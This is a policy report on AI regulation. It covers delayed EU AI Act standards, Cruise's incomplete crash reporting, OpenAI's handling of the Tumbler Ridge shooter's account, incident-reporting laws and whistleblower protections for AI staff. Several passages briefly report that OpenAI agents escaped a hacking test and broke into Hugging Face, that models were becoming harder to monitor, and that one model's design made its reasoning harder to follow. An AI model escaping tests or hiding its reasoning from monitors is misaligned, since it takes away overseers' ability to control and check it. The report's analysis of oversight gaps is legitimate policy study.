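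The Commission asked for a new standard because it found that the goals and definitions of the existing international standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, did not match the quality management the Act requires. Adopting ISO/IEC 42001 would have been faster, but companies could then have earned a presumption of conformity with the Act by meeting a standard written for different goals.

CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) reports that ANEC, which represents consumers in European standardisation, expects the new standard to strengthen safeguards against unsafe, unfair or misleading AI. That is plausible for companies that have had no procedures, but good procedures don't guarantee a good test. Even if the chatbot's maker documented its report form, trained every tester to use it and audited the completed forms each year, the form would still have a single box for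 the pass rate.

The Commission had requested standards on ten subjects. On 21 October 2026, when the Parliament's researchers updated their note, only the standard on quality management had a reference in the Official Journal, and those on the other nine subjects were still in development. The table gives an example of what the chatbot's maker might want to learn from each of them.

| Missing standard | A question for the medicine chatbot's maker |
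|---|---|
| Risk management | Which foreseeable mistakes by parents must it plan for, such as entering a child's weight in pounds? |
| Quality and governance of data | How many cases of babies under six months should the data contain? |
| Record-keeping | Must the log hold the whole conversation, or only the recommended dose? |
| Information for users | How should it describe the error rate to a hospital? |
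| Human oversight | How should it test whether nurses notice wrong doses? |
| Accuracy | Does a slightly high dose count the same as a tenfold overdose? |
| Robustness | How much may an answer change when a parent misspells a drug's name? |
| Cybersecurity | Which attacks must the chatbot withstand? |
| Conformity assessment | What evidence must the assessor examine? |

EN 18286 took just under a year from the opening of its enquiry to the publication of its reference in the Official Journal. At that pace, a draft that enters its enquiry after mid-December 2026 will get its reference after the first duties begin in December 2027. Skipping the formal vote would save some time, but serious objections during the enquiry would cancel that saving. Companies also need months to redesign a product after a standard appears.

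The July 2026 amendment requires the Commission to request further documents from CEN and CENELEC, including standards where appropriate, to help companies that must comply with both the AI Act and a product law. These documents are supposed to build on the AI Act's harmonised standards, but the standards on nine subjects are missing.

### Common specifications and the code of practice

Article 41 of the AI Act lets the Commission write its own technical rules, called common specifications, if CEN and CENELEC refuse a request for a standard, miss the deadline or deliver a standard that falls short, for example by neglecting fundamental rights. The Commission must also expect that no reference to a suitable standard will be published in the Official Journal within a reasonable time. After the standards bodies missed two deadlines, the Commission had at least an arguable case for using this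 power.

Common specifications can replace most of what a harmonised standard provides. A company that follows them gets the same presumption of conformity, and a manufacturer that uses them can still choose to skip the outside assessor. They are also somewhat stricter, because a company that chooses another method must justify that its solution is at least equivalent.

Common specifications do not supply the missing expertise, however. The Commission has said it has enough in-house knowledge to review the standards for the AI Act, but reviewing a draft is easier than writing one, and it would face the same unsettled questions about nurses and planted errors. They are also temporary, because the Commission has to repeal them once it publishes a reference to a standard on the same subject. A company might then redesign its product for the Commission's rules and again for the standard. In the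 July 2026 amendment, legislators listed common specifications among the aids that were also late.

The other substitute is a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, the large models that companies such as OpenAI and Google sell for many uses. The Act's rules for these models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission began enforcing them a year later, as EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reported. By October 2026 the Commission had not yet requested harmonised standards for these models, and it points developers to the code instead. Among other things, the code requires developers to allocate responsibility for managing risks, as the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains.

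Developers can rely on the code to show that they comply if the Commission has judged it adequate. But the July 2026 amendment states that such codes have "limited legal effect" and give no presumption of conformity. Regulators therefore don't have to disprove the compliance of a developer that follows a code, whereas they would for one that follows a harmonised standard.

The code also does little for a company that builds on another developer's model. If the chatbot's maker uses a model from a developer that follows the code, it may receive better information about the model, but it still has to show that nurses can oversee the chatbot and that the doses are accurate. A high-risk system's provider and its model supplier must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs, and the amendment also exposes them to a fine if they don't.

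### Who writes the rules

Some of the questions left to the missing standards are ethical as well as technical. Before an engineer can test whether a hiring tool treats men and women fairly, someone has to decide how large a difference in error rates is tolerable. Critics object that private committees decide such questions in meetings the public can't follow.

The EU's highest court has made this objection harder to dismiss. In a 2016 case about faulty rock fill under an Irish building, it held that harmonised standards are part of EU law and that the Commission must monitor their preparation in detail. In 2024 it found an overriding public interest in access to finished harmonised standards. Readers must still buy the first AI standard to see its complete text, according to the catalogue entry in CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

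In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions. It argued that work on the AI standards was "heavily unbalanced and dominated by a few large companies". It wanted the Commission to disclose the experts' employers, require consultants to declare their clients, make minutes and working papers public, and improve the representation of society's interests.

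The group had already asked the Commission who employed JTC 21's experts and requested the agendas and minutes of one working group. The Commission's department for digital policy replied that it did not receive the agendas and minutes directly and held no documents showing the experts' affiliations. Yet seven Commission officials were registered as observers in JTC 21 and could attend meetings with the experts. Five of the seven worked in the unit that supervises the AI Act.

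In its defence, the European Commission told the Ombudsman in February 2026 that standardisation was a "private, independently operating activity, market driven and consensus-based". It accepted its duty to monitor the process and check the results against the law, but said it could not interfere in the technical content of a standard that met its legal purpose. Its officials explain the Act to the experts drafting the standards and try to catch faults early so that the Commission does not have to reject a finished standard. After the Commission publishes a reference to a standard, the European Parliament and member states can formally object, and the Commission can restrict or withdraw the reference.

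The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, was not satisfied at first. In a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she wrote that important issues remained, given the standards' legal status and possible effect on fundamental rights. The court had required access to finished standards but had not decided whether the public should also see minutes and lists of participants.

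Anjinho closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviewed the substance of standards before approving them and was working to involve more of civil society. She still encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more transparency and made several suggestions. Two days later her office announced the result under the headline *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), which omits the finding in the Commission's favour.

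An ombudsman cannot order the Commission to do anything, but the inquiry into this complaint led the Commission to obtain documents and further information from the standards organisations for Anjinho's staff to inspect. The Commission can evidently get at least some of this material when it asks.

Defenders of the process reply that consensus needs time, expertise and wide participation, and that JTC 21 has all three. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported around 200 registered participants at the Copenhagen meeting. ANEC says its experts contributed to the first standard from the beginning. An EU-backed fellowship programme has also given more than €7 million to over 900 European experts on digital standards, not only those for AI.

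These figures show that people from outside industry can take part in JTC 21, but they don't measure their influence. A large company can pay several employees to attend every working group for years, while a consumer organisation may have to choose one group.

Engineers from AI companies know which tests work, which is a good reason to let them write much of the text. Their expertise is a weaker reason to withhold their employers' names, since publishing a list takes little time and would not remove anyone from the committee. Publishing detailed minutes is harder to justify, because experts might speak less openly about their own products' faults, or employers might stop sending them. The Commission could reasonably insist on the names first.

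Speeding up the work made the dispute worse. CEN and CENELEC stressed that the small drafting group's texts would still go to the working groups for comment and then to a public enquiry. But if members skip the formal vote, the organisations will deal with comments from the enquiry only in the standard's next version. A patients' group could point out a serious flaw in the human oversight standard during the enquiry, and the flawed version could still gain legal effect.

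Delay also makes the Commission's main power, refusing a standard, less credible as a check. A refusal in the autumn of 2027 would leave companies without that standard weeks before the duties begin, so officials would have a strong reason to accept a mediocre text and ask for improvements later.

### Whether legislators should have waited

The timetable gives critics a strong argument that the law required too much. Harmonised standards work well for products such as lifts, where engineers had decades of experience before anyone wrote the standard. Researchers still disagree about how to measure whether a person is overseeing an AI system properly, yet the Commission requested standards on human oversight and nine other subjects at once. In July 2026 the legislators concluded that compliance was more burdensome than they had expected, and that the late standards risked raising costs significantly.

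A lack of standards would also have hurt careful companies most. A careful firm might have paid lawyers and testers to guess what Article 14 meant, while a careless competitor wrote two pages and waited to see whether a regulator objected. Regulators in different countries might have interpreted the same wording differently, a risk the amendment mentions.

Critics of the delay can argue that harmonised standards are voluntary, so their absence never made compliance impossible. The EU's data protection regulation took effect in 2018 without them. Companies argued over its vague phrases, and regulators and courts gradually settled what they meant. A few decisions about real products may clarify a law more than years of waiting for a perfect text. During the delay, people rejected by a faulty hiring tool lack the protection that legislators had promised them from August 2026, and some of those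 tools will remain exempt afterwards.

The amendment treated nearly all the high-risk requirements alike, although some depend on standards more than others. Without waiting for JTC 21, a company can keep logs, write honest instructions and name a person who can switch the system off. Legislators could have kept the original dates for those duties and postponed only the ones that need an agreed measurement, such as accuracy and robustness. That would have been more complicated, and the unfinished national authorities would still have been a problem, but engineers and regulators would have begun to learn from each other. The experts drafting the remaining standards could have used what they learned.

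### Canada and Colorado

Canada's proposed law left even more to be decided later. The government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in 2022 as part of a larger bill, and the original text left regulations to define the "high-impact" systems it would cover. A Canadian company therefore could not tell whether it would have any duties, whereas a European company at least knows from the AI Act that its hiring tool is high-risk. The bill lapsed when Parliament's session ended in January 2025, and the regulations were never made.

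Colorado legislators avoided the wait by referring to existing documents. Their 2024 law on high-risk AI, in its original form, required companies that use such systems to run a risk management programme. The benchmark for these programmes was the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The law also accepted ISO/IEC 42001, which the European Commission had found unsuitable for the AI Act's rules on quality management.

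A Colorado bank could therefore start work as soon as the law passed. But the federal framework was written to suit any organisation and doesn't prescribe how much risk is tolerable, so the bank would not have found an acceptable error rate in it. Colorado's legislators postponed the law in 2025, even though the documents it relied on were ready.

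## What companies tell regulators after something goes wrong

When a product hurts someone, the regulator usually depends on the company for the facts. An engineer sees the data, lawyers and policy staff decide what to report, and an official who wasn't there reads their report. Facts can get lost at each step even if nobody lies.

Cruise, a driverless taxi company mostly owned by General Motors (GM), left an unusually detailed record of what it told regulators after a crash in 2023. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined more than 205,000 documents, interviewed 88 people and reported to the boards of Cruise and GM. Cruise (2024) filed the report with a California regulator.

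### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and made the car pull over, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it.

Evidence of the dragging reached Cruise within hours. A contractor at the scene photographed a trail of blood and saw skin on the road two or three car lengths from where the car had stopped. Following instructions that he believed were meant to protect the woman's privacy, he brought his phone to the office instead of posting the pictures to the usual chat channel. The car's 45-second video showed the dragging and was ready at 2:14 a.m., but the system did not alert anyone until 6:28, when all the car's other data had uploaded.

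Matt Wood, Cruise's director of systems integrity, worked out from technical data that the car had moved again with the woman trapped beneath it. At 3:45 a.m. he posted this in a chat channel with 77 members. Staff discussed the dragging at a 6:00 crisis meeting that more than 100 people joined. The engineers had described the problem clearly, and senior leaders discussed it at 6:45, three hours after Wood's post.

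Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with the press. Early news stories had blamed the Cruise car and left out the Nissan, and one vice president wrote that the company was "under siege". The leaders decided not to correct Cruise's public statement. Until the afternoon, communications staff kept telling reporters that the car had stopped immediately after the impact.

Policy staff and lawyers then prepared to brief the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. According to notes from their preparatory meeting, a deputy general counsel considered the car's second movement the "Biggest issue candidly". The team decided to play the full video and wait for questions, which employees described as letting the video speak for itself.

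Wood played the video from his home computer, and his internet connection kept failing. At least two participants recalled that he also paused it after the impact to take questions and never restarted it. The NHTSA officials did not see the car move again and did not ask about it. One of Cruise's lawyers wrote afterwards that the video had cut out before that point. Cruise sent NHTSA the file that afternoon, but nobody contacted the officials to point out what they had missed.

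The same thing happened an hour later with the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issued Cruise's driverless permit. DMV officials remembered a video that ended when the car first stopped. Most of the Cruise staff present remembered playing the full video, and a forensic check of Wood's computer could not determine whether they had. Another employee recalled hearing that a participant had said, "we're kind of lucky they didn't ask."

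At 3:30 p.m. Wood showed the video to San Francisco's transport, police and fire officials, this time over a good connection. They noticed the car move, asked to see the video again, and asked whether the woman was underneath, which Cruise's staff confirmed. The plan could therefore disclose the most important fact, but only if a home internet connection worked well enough and officials watched a distressing video to the end.

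NHTSA also required a written report within a day, with "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". Cruise gave the job to a paralegal who did not know about the dragging. He sent his draft to a communications director and two lawyers who had been on the NHTSA call, but none of them raised the dragging. The final version described the Nissan as "deflecting" the pedestrian instead of "launching" her.

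Cruise's update to NHTSA was due after ten days, and a paralegal alone decided whether it needed anything new. He asked colleagues for updates, "in particular" on the pedestrian. One replied, "Unfortunately no," meaning that he had no news of her medical condition. The paralegal took this to mean that nothing had changed and filed the old account again. Cruise first described the dragging in a report to NHTSA on 3 November, after GM had pressed it to do so.

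More than 200 employees joined the online "war room", but none of them was responsible for making sure that regulators knew about the dragging. Quinn Emanuel concluded that there was "no captain of the ship". The paralegal who was supposed to report the dragging did not know about it, although the lawyers who reviewed the draft did.

| Agency | What Cruise gave it | What it imposed |
|---|---|---|
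| California DMV | A briefing on 3 October that did not mention the dragging; the full video on 13 October | Suspension of the driverless permit on 24 October |
| NHTSA | An interrupted video, then the full file, on 3 October; two written reports without the dragging | A $1.5 million penalty and two years of extra reporting |
| California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates taxi services | A phone call on 3 October; the full video on 19 October, with a written account that left out the dragging | A $112,500 penalty |
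| US Attorney's Office | Cooperation with a criminal investigation | A $500,000 fine and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement |

The utilities commission fined Cruise the maximum, $7,500 for each of the 15 days on which the company withheld information, according to Claims Journal (2024). NHTSA's *Consent Order*, signed in September 2024, also required Cruise to report regularly on its software updates, traffic violations and safety measures. In all, Cruise paid about $2.1 million. The DMV imposed no fine, but its suspension stopped Cruise's driverless service in California. Cruise then paused driverless operations everywhere, recalled 950 vehicle systems and cut 24% of its staff.

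The state's crash reporting also had a gap. The DMV has a crash form that asks for a written description, but Cruise understood it to apply only to cars operating under a testing permit. The car in the crash had a deployment permit, so Cruise believed it did not have to give the DMV a written account.

Whether Cruise meant to mislead anyone is still disputed. Quinn Emanuel found that the evidence it reviewed did not establish that Cruise intended to deceive, and noted that Cruise had sent NHTSA the full video the day after the crash. Its investigators did not interview any regulators. Bryant Walker Smith (2024) pointed out that the firm's clients included both GM and Cruise, and that its report did not describe GM's internal discussions.

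In November 2024, Cruise accepted responsibility for providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence a federal investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. The admission is weaker evidence than a verdict, because a company may prefer admitting a charge and paying a modest fine to going to trial. But prosecutors focused on the written report, which Cruise left uncorrected for a month, so the offence did not depend on hiding the video.

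### The Uber test car in Arizona

An Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) did not require companies to report such crashes until June 2021. Most of what the public knows about Uber's failures comes from *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents.

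KPBS (2019) reported that Herzberg was walking her bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk. The car detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept reclassifying her, so it could not predict her path. According to Smart Cities Dive, the car recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before the crash.

Uber had programmed the car to wait one second before braking hard, because false alarms might otherwise make it stop suddenly in traffic. That delay used up most of the time left before the crash. According to AP's *NTSB Releases Report on Fatal Self-Driving Accident* (2019), the car was also not designed to brake hard to make an unavoidable crash less severe. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software was driving.

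Uber was relying on the safety driver, who was looking at her phone. Five months earlier, the company had cut the number of test drivers in each car from two to one. Streetsblog California (2019) reported that Uber's Arizona test team had no formal safety plan, dedicated safety staff or proper operating procedures. An engineer worried about the one-second pause would have had no safety department to report it to.

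The regulators were no better able to find out about it. The NTSB faulted Arizona's transport department for insufficient oversight of testing. It also recommended that NHTSA require companies testing such cars on public roads to submit safety self-assessments, which were voluntary at the time. The NTSB investigates crashes but cannot order anyone to follow its recommendations. It sent these recommendations on 11 December and asked for a response within 90 days (NTSB, 2019). NHTSA replied on 6 March, just within the deadline (NHTSA, 2020).

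The crash reporting rules that NHTSA introduced in 2021 would have required Uber to report Herzberg's death within a day, but not to explain its braking software before putting the car on the road.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025, OpenAI decided not to tell the police about a teenager in British Columbia whose ChatGPT conversations described gun violence. Its automated systems had flagged her account, and the company banned it after human reviewers examined it. In February 2026, according to Canadian police, she killed eight people and injured about 25 in the town of Tumbler Ridge, then killed herself (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting*, 2026).

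The warning had prompted a debate inside OpenAI, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter's chats* (2026). The law firm Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* cites a Wall Street Journal report that about a dozen employees reviewed the account, some wanted to contact the police, and the company's leaders decided against it.

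OpenAI told reporters that the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account had not met its threshold for contacting the police, which was "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". The Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026) reports that OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after the shooting.

There are good reasons for a high threshold for reporting users to the police. If one in 100,000 of the 500 million people using ChatGPT each week in spring 2025 wrote something violent enough to alarm a reviewer, OpenAI would be sending the police 5,000 reports a week, many of them about novelists or people who were angry or ill. A visit from armed officers can itself be dangerous. But in this case, reviewers had already singled out an account they thought worth banning, and some of them reportedly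 wanted to call the police. The ban did not make the user any less dangerous to the people around her, or even keep her off ChatGPT. OpenAI found after the attack that she had used a second account.

On 26 February, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's minister for AI that the company had made its criteria for contacting the police more flexible. It would now consider doing so even if a user had not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. She wrote that under the new criteria, OpenAI would report the June 2025 account if it discovered it today. The company also promised to set up a direct contact with Canadian police, improve its detection of banned users who return, and periodically reassess the thresholds of its automated systems.

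OpenAI had begun revising its criteria with outside experts "several months" before the letter, so apparently before the attack. O'Leary did not mention any review of accounts banned under the older criteria. Such a review might have found this account in time to warn someone.

In April, OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, apologised in a letter. The Next Web (2026) noted that the letter did not acknowledge that employees had recommended reporting the account and been overruled. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient".

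### What the law requires companies to report

OpenAI set its own criteria for contacting the police. New laws on AI incidents would not have changed its decision in June 2025, because they mostly apply after harm has happened. The laws differ in how they define an incident and in how much the public learns.

| Law | Who reports | What counts | Recipient and deadline | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
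| EU AI Act, general-purpose models (since August 2025) | Developers of the most capable models | Death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, serious damage to property or the environment | The Commission's AI Office, without undue delay | No automatic publication |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (first duties from December 2027) | Providers of the systems | The same | National authorities, normally within 15 days; sooner for deaths and critical infrastructure | No automatic publication |
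| California's SB 53 (since January 2026) | Developers of frontier models | Catastrophic harm; injury or death from stolen model weights or loss of control; some cases in which a model deceives its developer | The Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days | An anonymised annual summary, from 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large frontier developers | Critical safety incidents, defined much as in California | The state, within 72 hours | Annual reports from a new state office |

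California has a shorter deadline of 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. If an incident involves a breach of personal data, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also requires the company to tell the data protection authority within 72 hours.

Suppose the medicine chatbot recommends too much fever medicine for a baby, who recovers after a week in hospital, and the parents complain to the chatbot's maker. In California, nobody has to report this as an AI incident. The chatbot's maker uses another company's model, so it is not a frontier developer. The company that developed the model has not lost control of it, nobody stole the weights, and the harm to one baby is far below the scale of a catastrophe.

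In Europe, if a chatbot that counts as a medical device seriously harms a patient's health, its maker has to report the injury under the medical device rules, normally within 15 days. The AI Act leaves most such injuries to those rules so that companies don't have to report them twice. If the fault lies in the underlying model, its developer may also have to tell the AI Office, but it can do that only if the chatbot's maker or the patient's parents have told it about the injury. If the chatbot counts as neither a medical device nor a high-risk system, the maker has no duty under the AI Act to report the injury.

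The Hugging Face break-in of summer 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped from a hacking test, is harder to classify. No one was hurt, so in California it would count as a reportable incident only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to evade its controls. That category excludes tests designed to provoke deception, but OpenAI had designed this test to measure hacking, so a lawyer could argue either way. In Europe, the code of practice for general-purpose models asks developers to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model within five days, although the Act covers only models on the European market.

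New York's 72-hour deadline should alert officials to incidents earlier, but an early report will contain less information. Cruise learned about the dragging within hours, so a longer deadline would not have improved its first report. That report left out the dragging because nobody checked it against what the engineers knew, and the ten-day update repeated the omission. A short deadline works best if an engineer who has seen the data has to approve both the first report and the update.

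### How many incidents leave a record

In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) looked for signs of monitoring and reporting in 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026. They drew the incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, after removing scams, misinformation and other cases that did not fit. They used software to search the reports for evidence of practices that the AI Act, the GDPR and the US framework for managing AI risks call for.

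In 77.1% of incidents there was no evidence of the continuing monitoring that the AI Act requires for high-risk systems. Among incidents that the researchers judged serious enough to need a report under the Act, there was no evidence of a report in 82.9%. Companies did act in many cases. In 57.5% of incidents someone recalled, suspended or withdrew the system, but usually only after the harm and often under outside pressure.

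These figures do not show how often companies broke the law. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems had not begun when the incidents happened, and a company may have reported an incident privately. For the GDPR, the researchers could not reach a conclusion in 92.2% of the 219 incidents it covered. A keyword search also cannot distinguish good reports from bad ones. It would show that Cruise reported its crash to NHTSA, but not that the report left out the car dragging a pedestrian.

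Companies detected only 24 of the 480 incidents through their own monitoring, and journalists, users, regulators and other outsiders found the rest. Of the 24 that companies detected, 87.5% at least partly met the AI Act's monitoring requirement, compared with 5.3% of the others. Mumtaz and colleagues caution that companies with good monitoring may be better run in other ways, and that problems a company fixes quietly never reach the database.

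The comparison has a more basic problem because the researchers counted how an incident was detected as part of their evidence of monitoring, so incidents that companies found themselves were bound to score better. The finding that outsiders discovered 95% of these incidents is more useful, though the database over-represents cases that became public.

### Whether the regulator can act

A complete report helps only if the agency that receives it can understand it and act on it. The European Commission has the stronger powers, since it can evaluate a general-purpose model, order it off the market or fine its developer.

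In November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents, including how many there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that the newest models were becoming harder to monitor.

These are sensible questions, but a regulator should ideally already know the number of incidents. The Commission asked months after the Hugging Face break-in, and it still depends on the companies for answers. In an open letter, several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to develop the capacity to check what developers declare, such as their computing power use and test results. They also wanted the Commission to follow its questions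 with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market.

California's reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, which is better known for handling earthquakes and wildfires. The office can collect reports and warn others, but only the attorney general can seek a fine in court. Neither can simply suspend a model the way the DMV suspended Cruise's permit.

The US federal government has a specialist body that tests AI models, but it is small and unsettled. Part of the Commerce Department, it was until recently the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It had no permanent leader in November 2026, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). The government had hired and fired one director within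 days in April, and the next resigned after a few months. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that political appointees could alter or suppress findings that embarrass the AI industry. Others argue that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money, which it needs.

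The centre has also stopped publishing its assessments of AI systems, and in August Congress began asking why. In September, President Trump asked AI companies to carry out "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, but his administration has not explained how it will check whether they do. Until the centre publishes again, outsiders cannot tell whether its staff are finding problems or whether anyone in government acts on them.

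## Employees and outside evaluators as a second route for warnings

A warning passed up through a company's managers stops if one of them ignores it. An employee can go around them by writing to the directors, a regulator or a journalist. Outside evaluators, researchers whom the company lets in to test its systems, don't work for those managers and can report what they find. But a company can punish the employee and shut the evaluator out, so both depend heavily on contracts and laws for protection.

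### One route against two

Suppose the tester of the medicine chatbot tells her team leader about the wrong doses. He tells the product manager, who tells the head of medical safety, who tells the release committee, which tells the vice-president. If each of these five handoffs succeeds nine times in ten, the warning has about a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of reaching the vice-president.

Suppose an outside evaluator finds the same fault and reports it by a separate route of equal quality. If each route fails about 41% of the time and they fail independently, both fail about 17% of the time, so about 83% of warnings get through by at least one route. For a single route to deliver 83%, each person on it would have to pass on about 96% of the warnings they receive.

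These figures are illustrative, and the gain depends on the routes being independent. If they share only the last handoff, about 79% of warnings arrive. If one executive controls both routes and blocks the same warnings on each, those warnings never arrive and the overall figure returns to 59%, the same as with one route.

A warning can also fail after it reaches executives. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty House Democrats wrote to OpenAI on 29 October 2026 about the Hugging Face break-in. Citing The New York Times, they wrote that two employees had warned executives months earlier that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time.

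OpenAI later replayed the break-in through its new monitors, which flagged it more than 30 hours ahead. The replay suggests that the two employees had found a real weakness, but it doesn't prove that better monitoring would have prevented the break-in, because engineers can more easily catch an attack when they already know what it looked like. The people the employees warned wanted the models to ship, and a director or an outside evaluator might have weighed the warning differently.

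### Exit agreements and the "right to warn" letter

Until 2024, OpenAI required departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, according to a Vox report in May of that year. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or broke the promise, could lose vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether a silent former employee had no complaints or had signed the agreement.

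Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign, although he expected to lose equity worth about 85% of his family's net worth. He also told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on employees who wanted to publish research on the risks of highly capable AI, and said the communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what those employees could publish.

CEO Sam Altman responded that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he had not known about the clause and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity. Within days the company removed the promise not to criticise it from its standard exit papers and released former employees from that promise, except where it was mutual. Even if OpenAI never carried out the threat, people with most of their savings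 at stake had good reason to keep quiet.

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to accept four principles:

1. The company makes no agreement that forbids criticism over risks, and does not take away earned pay or equity in retaliation.
2. Staff can raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
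3. Current and former staff can also raise concerns in public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. The company does not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough because they mainly protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet illegal.

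Companies have a stronger reason to resist the fourth principle than the others, because the employee herself would decide whether other channels had failed, and the company could not undo the disclosure. The signatories partly anticipated this objection by accepting that staff should not release confidential information while an adequate process exists.

OpenAI opened a hotline for concerns and in October 2024 published its policy on raising them. An employee who left after 2024 was much freer to criticise OpenAI than one who left before. For people still working there, that freedom depended on the company's rules about confidential information, which OpenAI applied to three of its safety researchers in 2026.

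### The dismissals of October 2026

The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals of Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni on 1 October 2026. Eight days later, OpenAI said it had fired them for a "breach of trust" after an investigation found that they had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, ABC News, 2026). The company added that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

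Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three safety team members for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit AI evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, and he added that talking to METR was his job. In its response to Forlini (2026), reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, OpenAI cited a pattern of misconduct by all three and did not connect the dismissals to METR.

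Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, which summarises reporting by The Wall Street Journal, adds that the company suspected a leak. In September a news article had described a design in the Astra model that made its reasoning harder for people to follow. OpenAI's security team looked for the source and asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones. The team found Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the safety group Redwood Research, that had disappearing messages switched on.

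In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied being the source of the leak and wrote that the article had hurt their work. They addressed their reply to three of OpenAI's oversight bodies, including the board's Safety and Security Committee. Balesni had been negotiating with other companies over commitments to keep models' reasoning readable. He said that board members and senior executives knew about this, and that he removed sensitive details before sharing anything.

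OpenAI's stated reason was that Wang had accessed an executive's email. She replied that she had received this access for recruiting, had asked the IT department to remove it, and had reported within minutes that she had accidentally opened a sensitive message.

The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. A company that suspects someone of leaking a model's design has to investigate, and disappearing messages destroy records that might have shown whether the senders were responsible, though many security-minded people use them routinely. OpenAI did not publish which rule each researcher had broken or what information they had mishandled. Employers often withhold such details about former staff, but this leaves the remaining employees guessing what they may say to an outsider.

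OpenAI's silence matters more for that problem than its motive. If staff believe they can be fired for talking to METR, they will tell it less, even if Korbak did break a rule. His case also shows that the two routes were less independent than they looked, since the outside investigators relied on a contact whom OpenAI could fire. Korbak and colleagues asked the company to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Doing so would take little effort and would strengthen OpenAI's case the next time it dismissed someone for breaking the rules.

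### What whistleblower law protects

California, the EU and the sponsors of a US federal bill have drawn the limits of protection differently.

| Law | Who has protection | What they may report | To whom | Dangers that break no law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (since January 2026) | Employees of frontier developers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | The attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate | Covered, if the risk is catastrophic |
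| EU whistleblower directive (for the AI Act, since August 2026) | Employees, former employees, contractors, job applicants and others with a work connection | Breaches of EU law | The employer's reporting channel or a public authority; the public in some cases | Mostly not covered |
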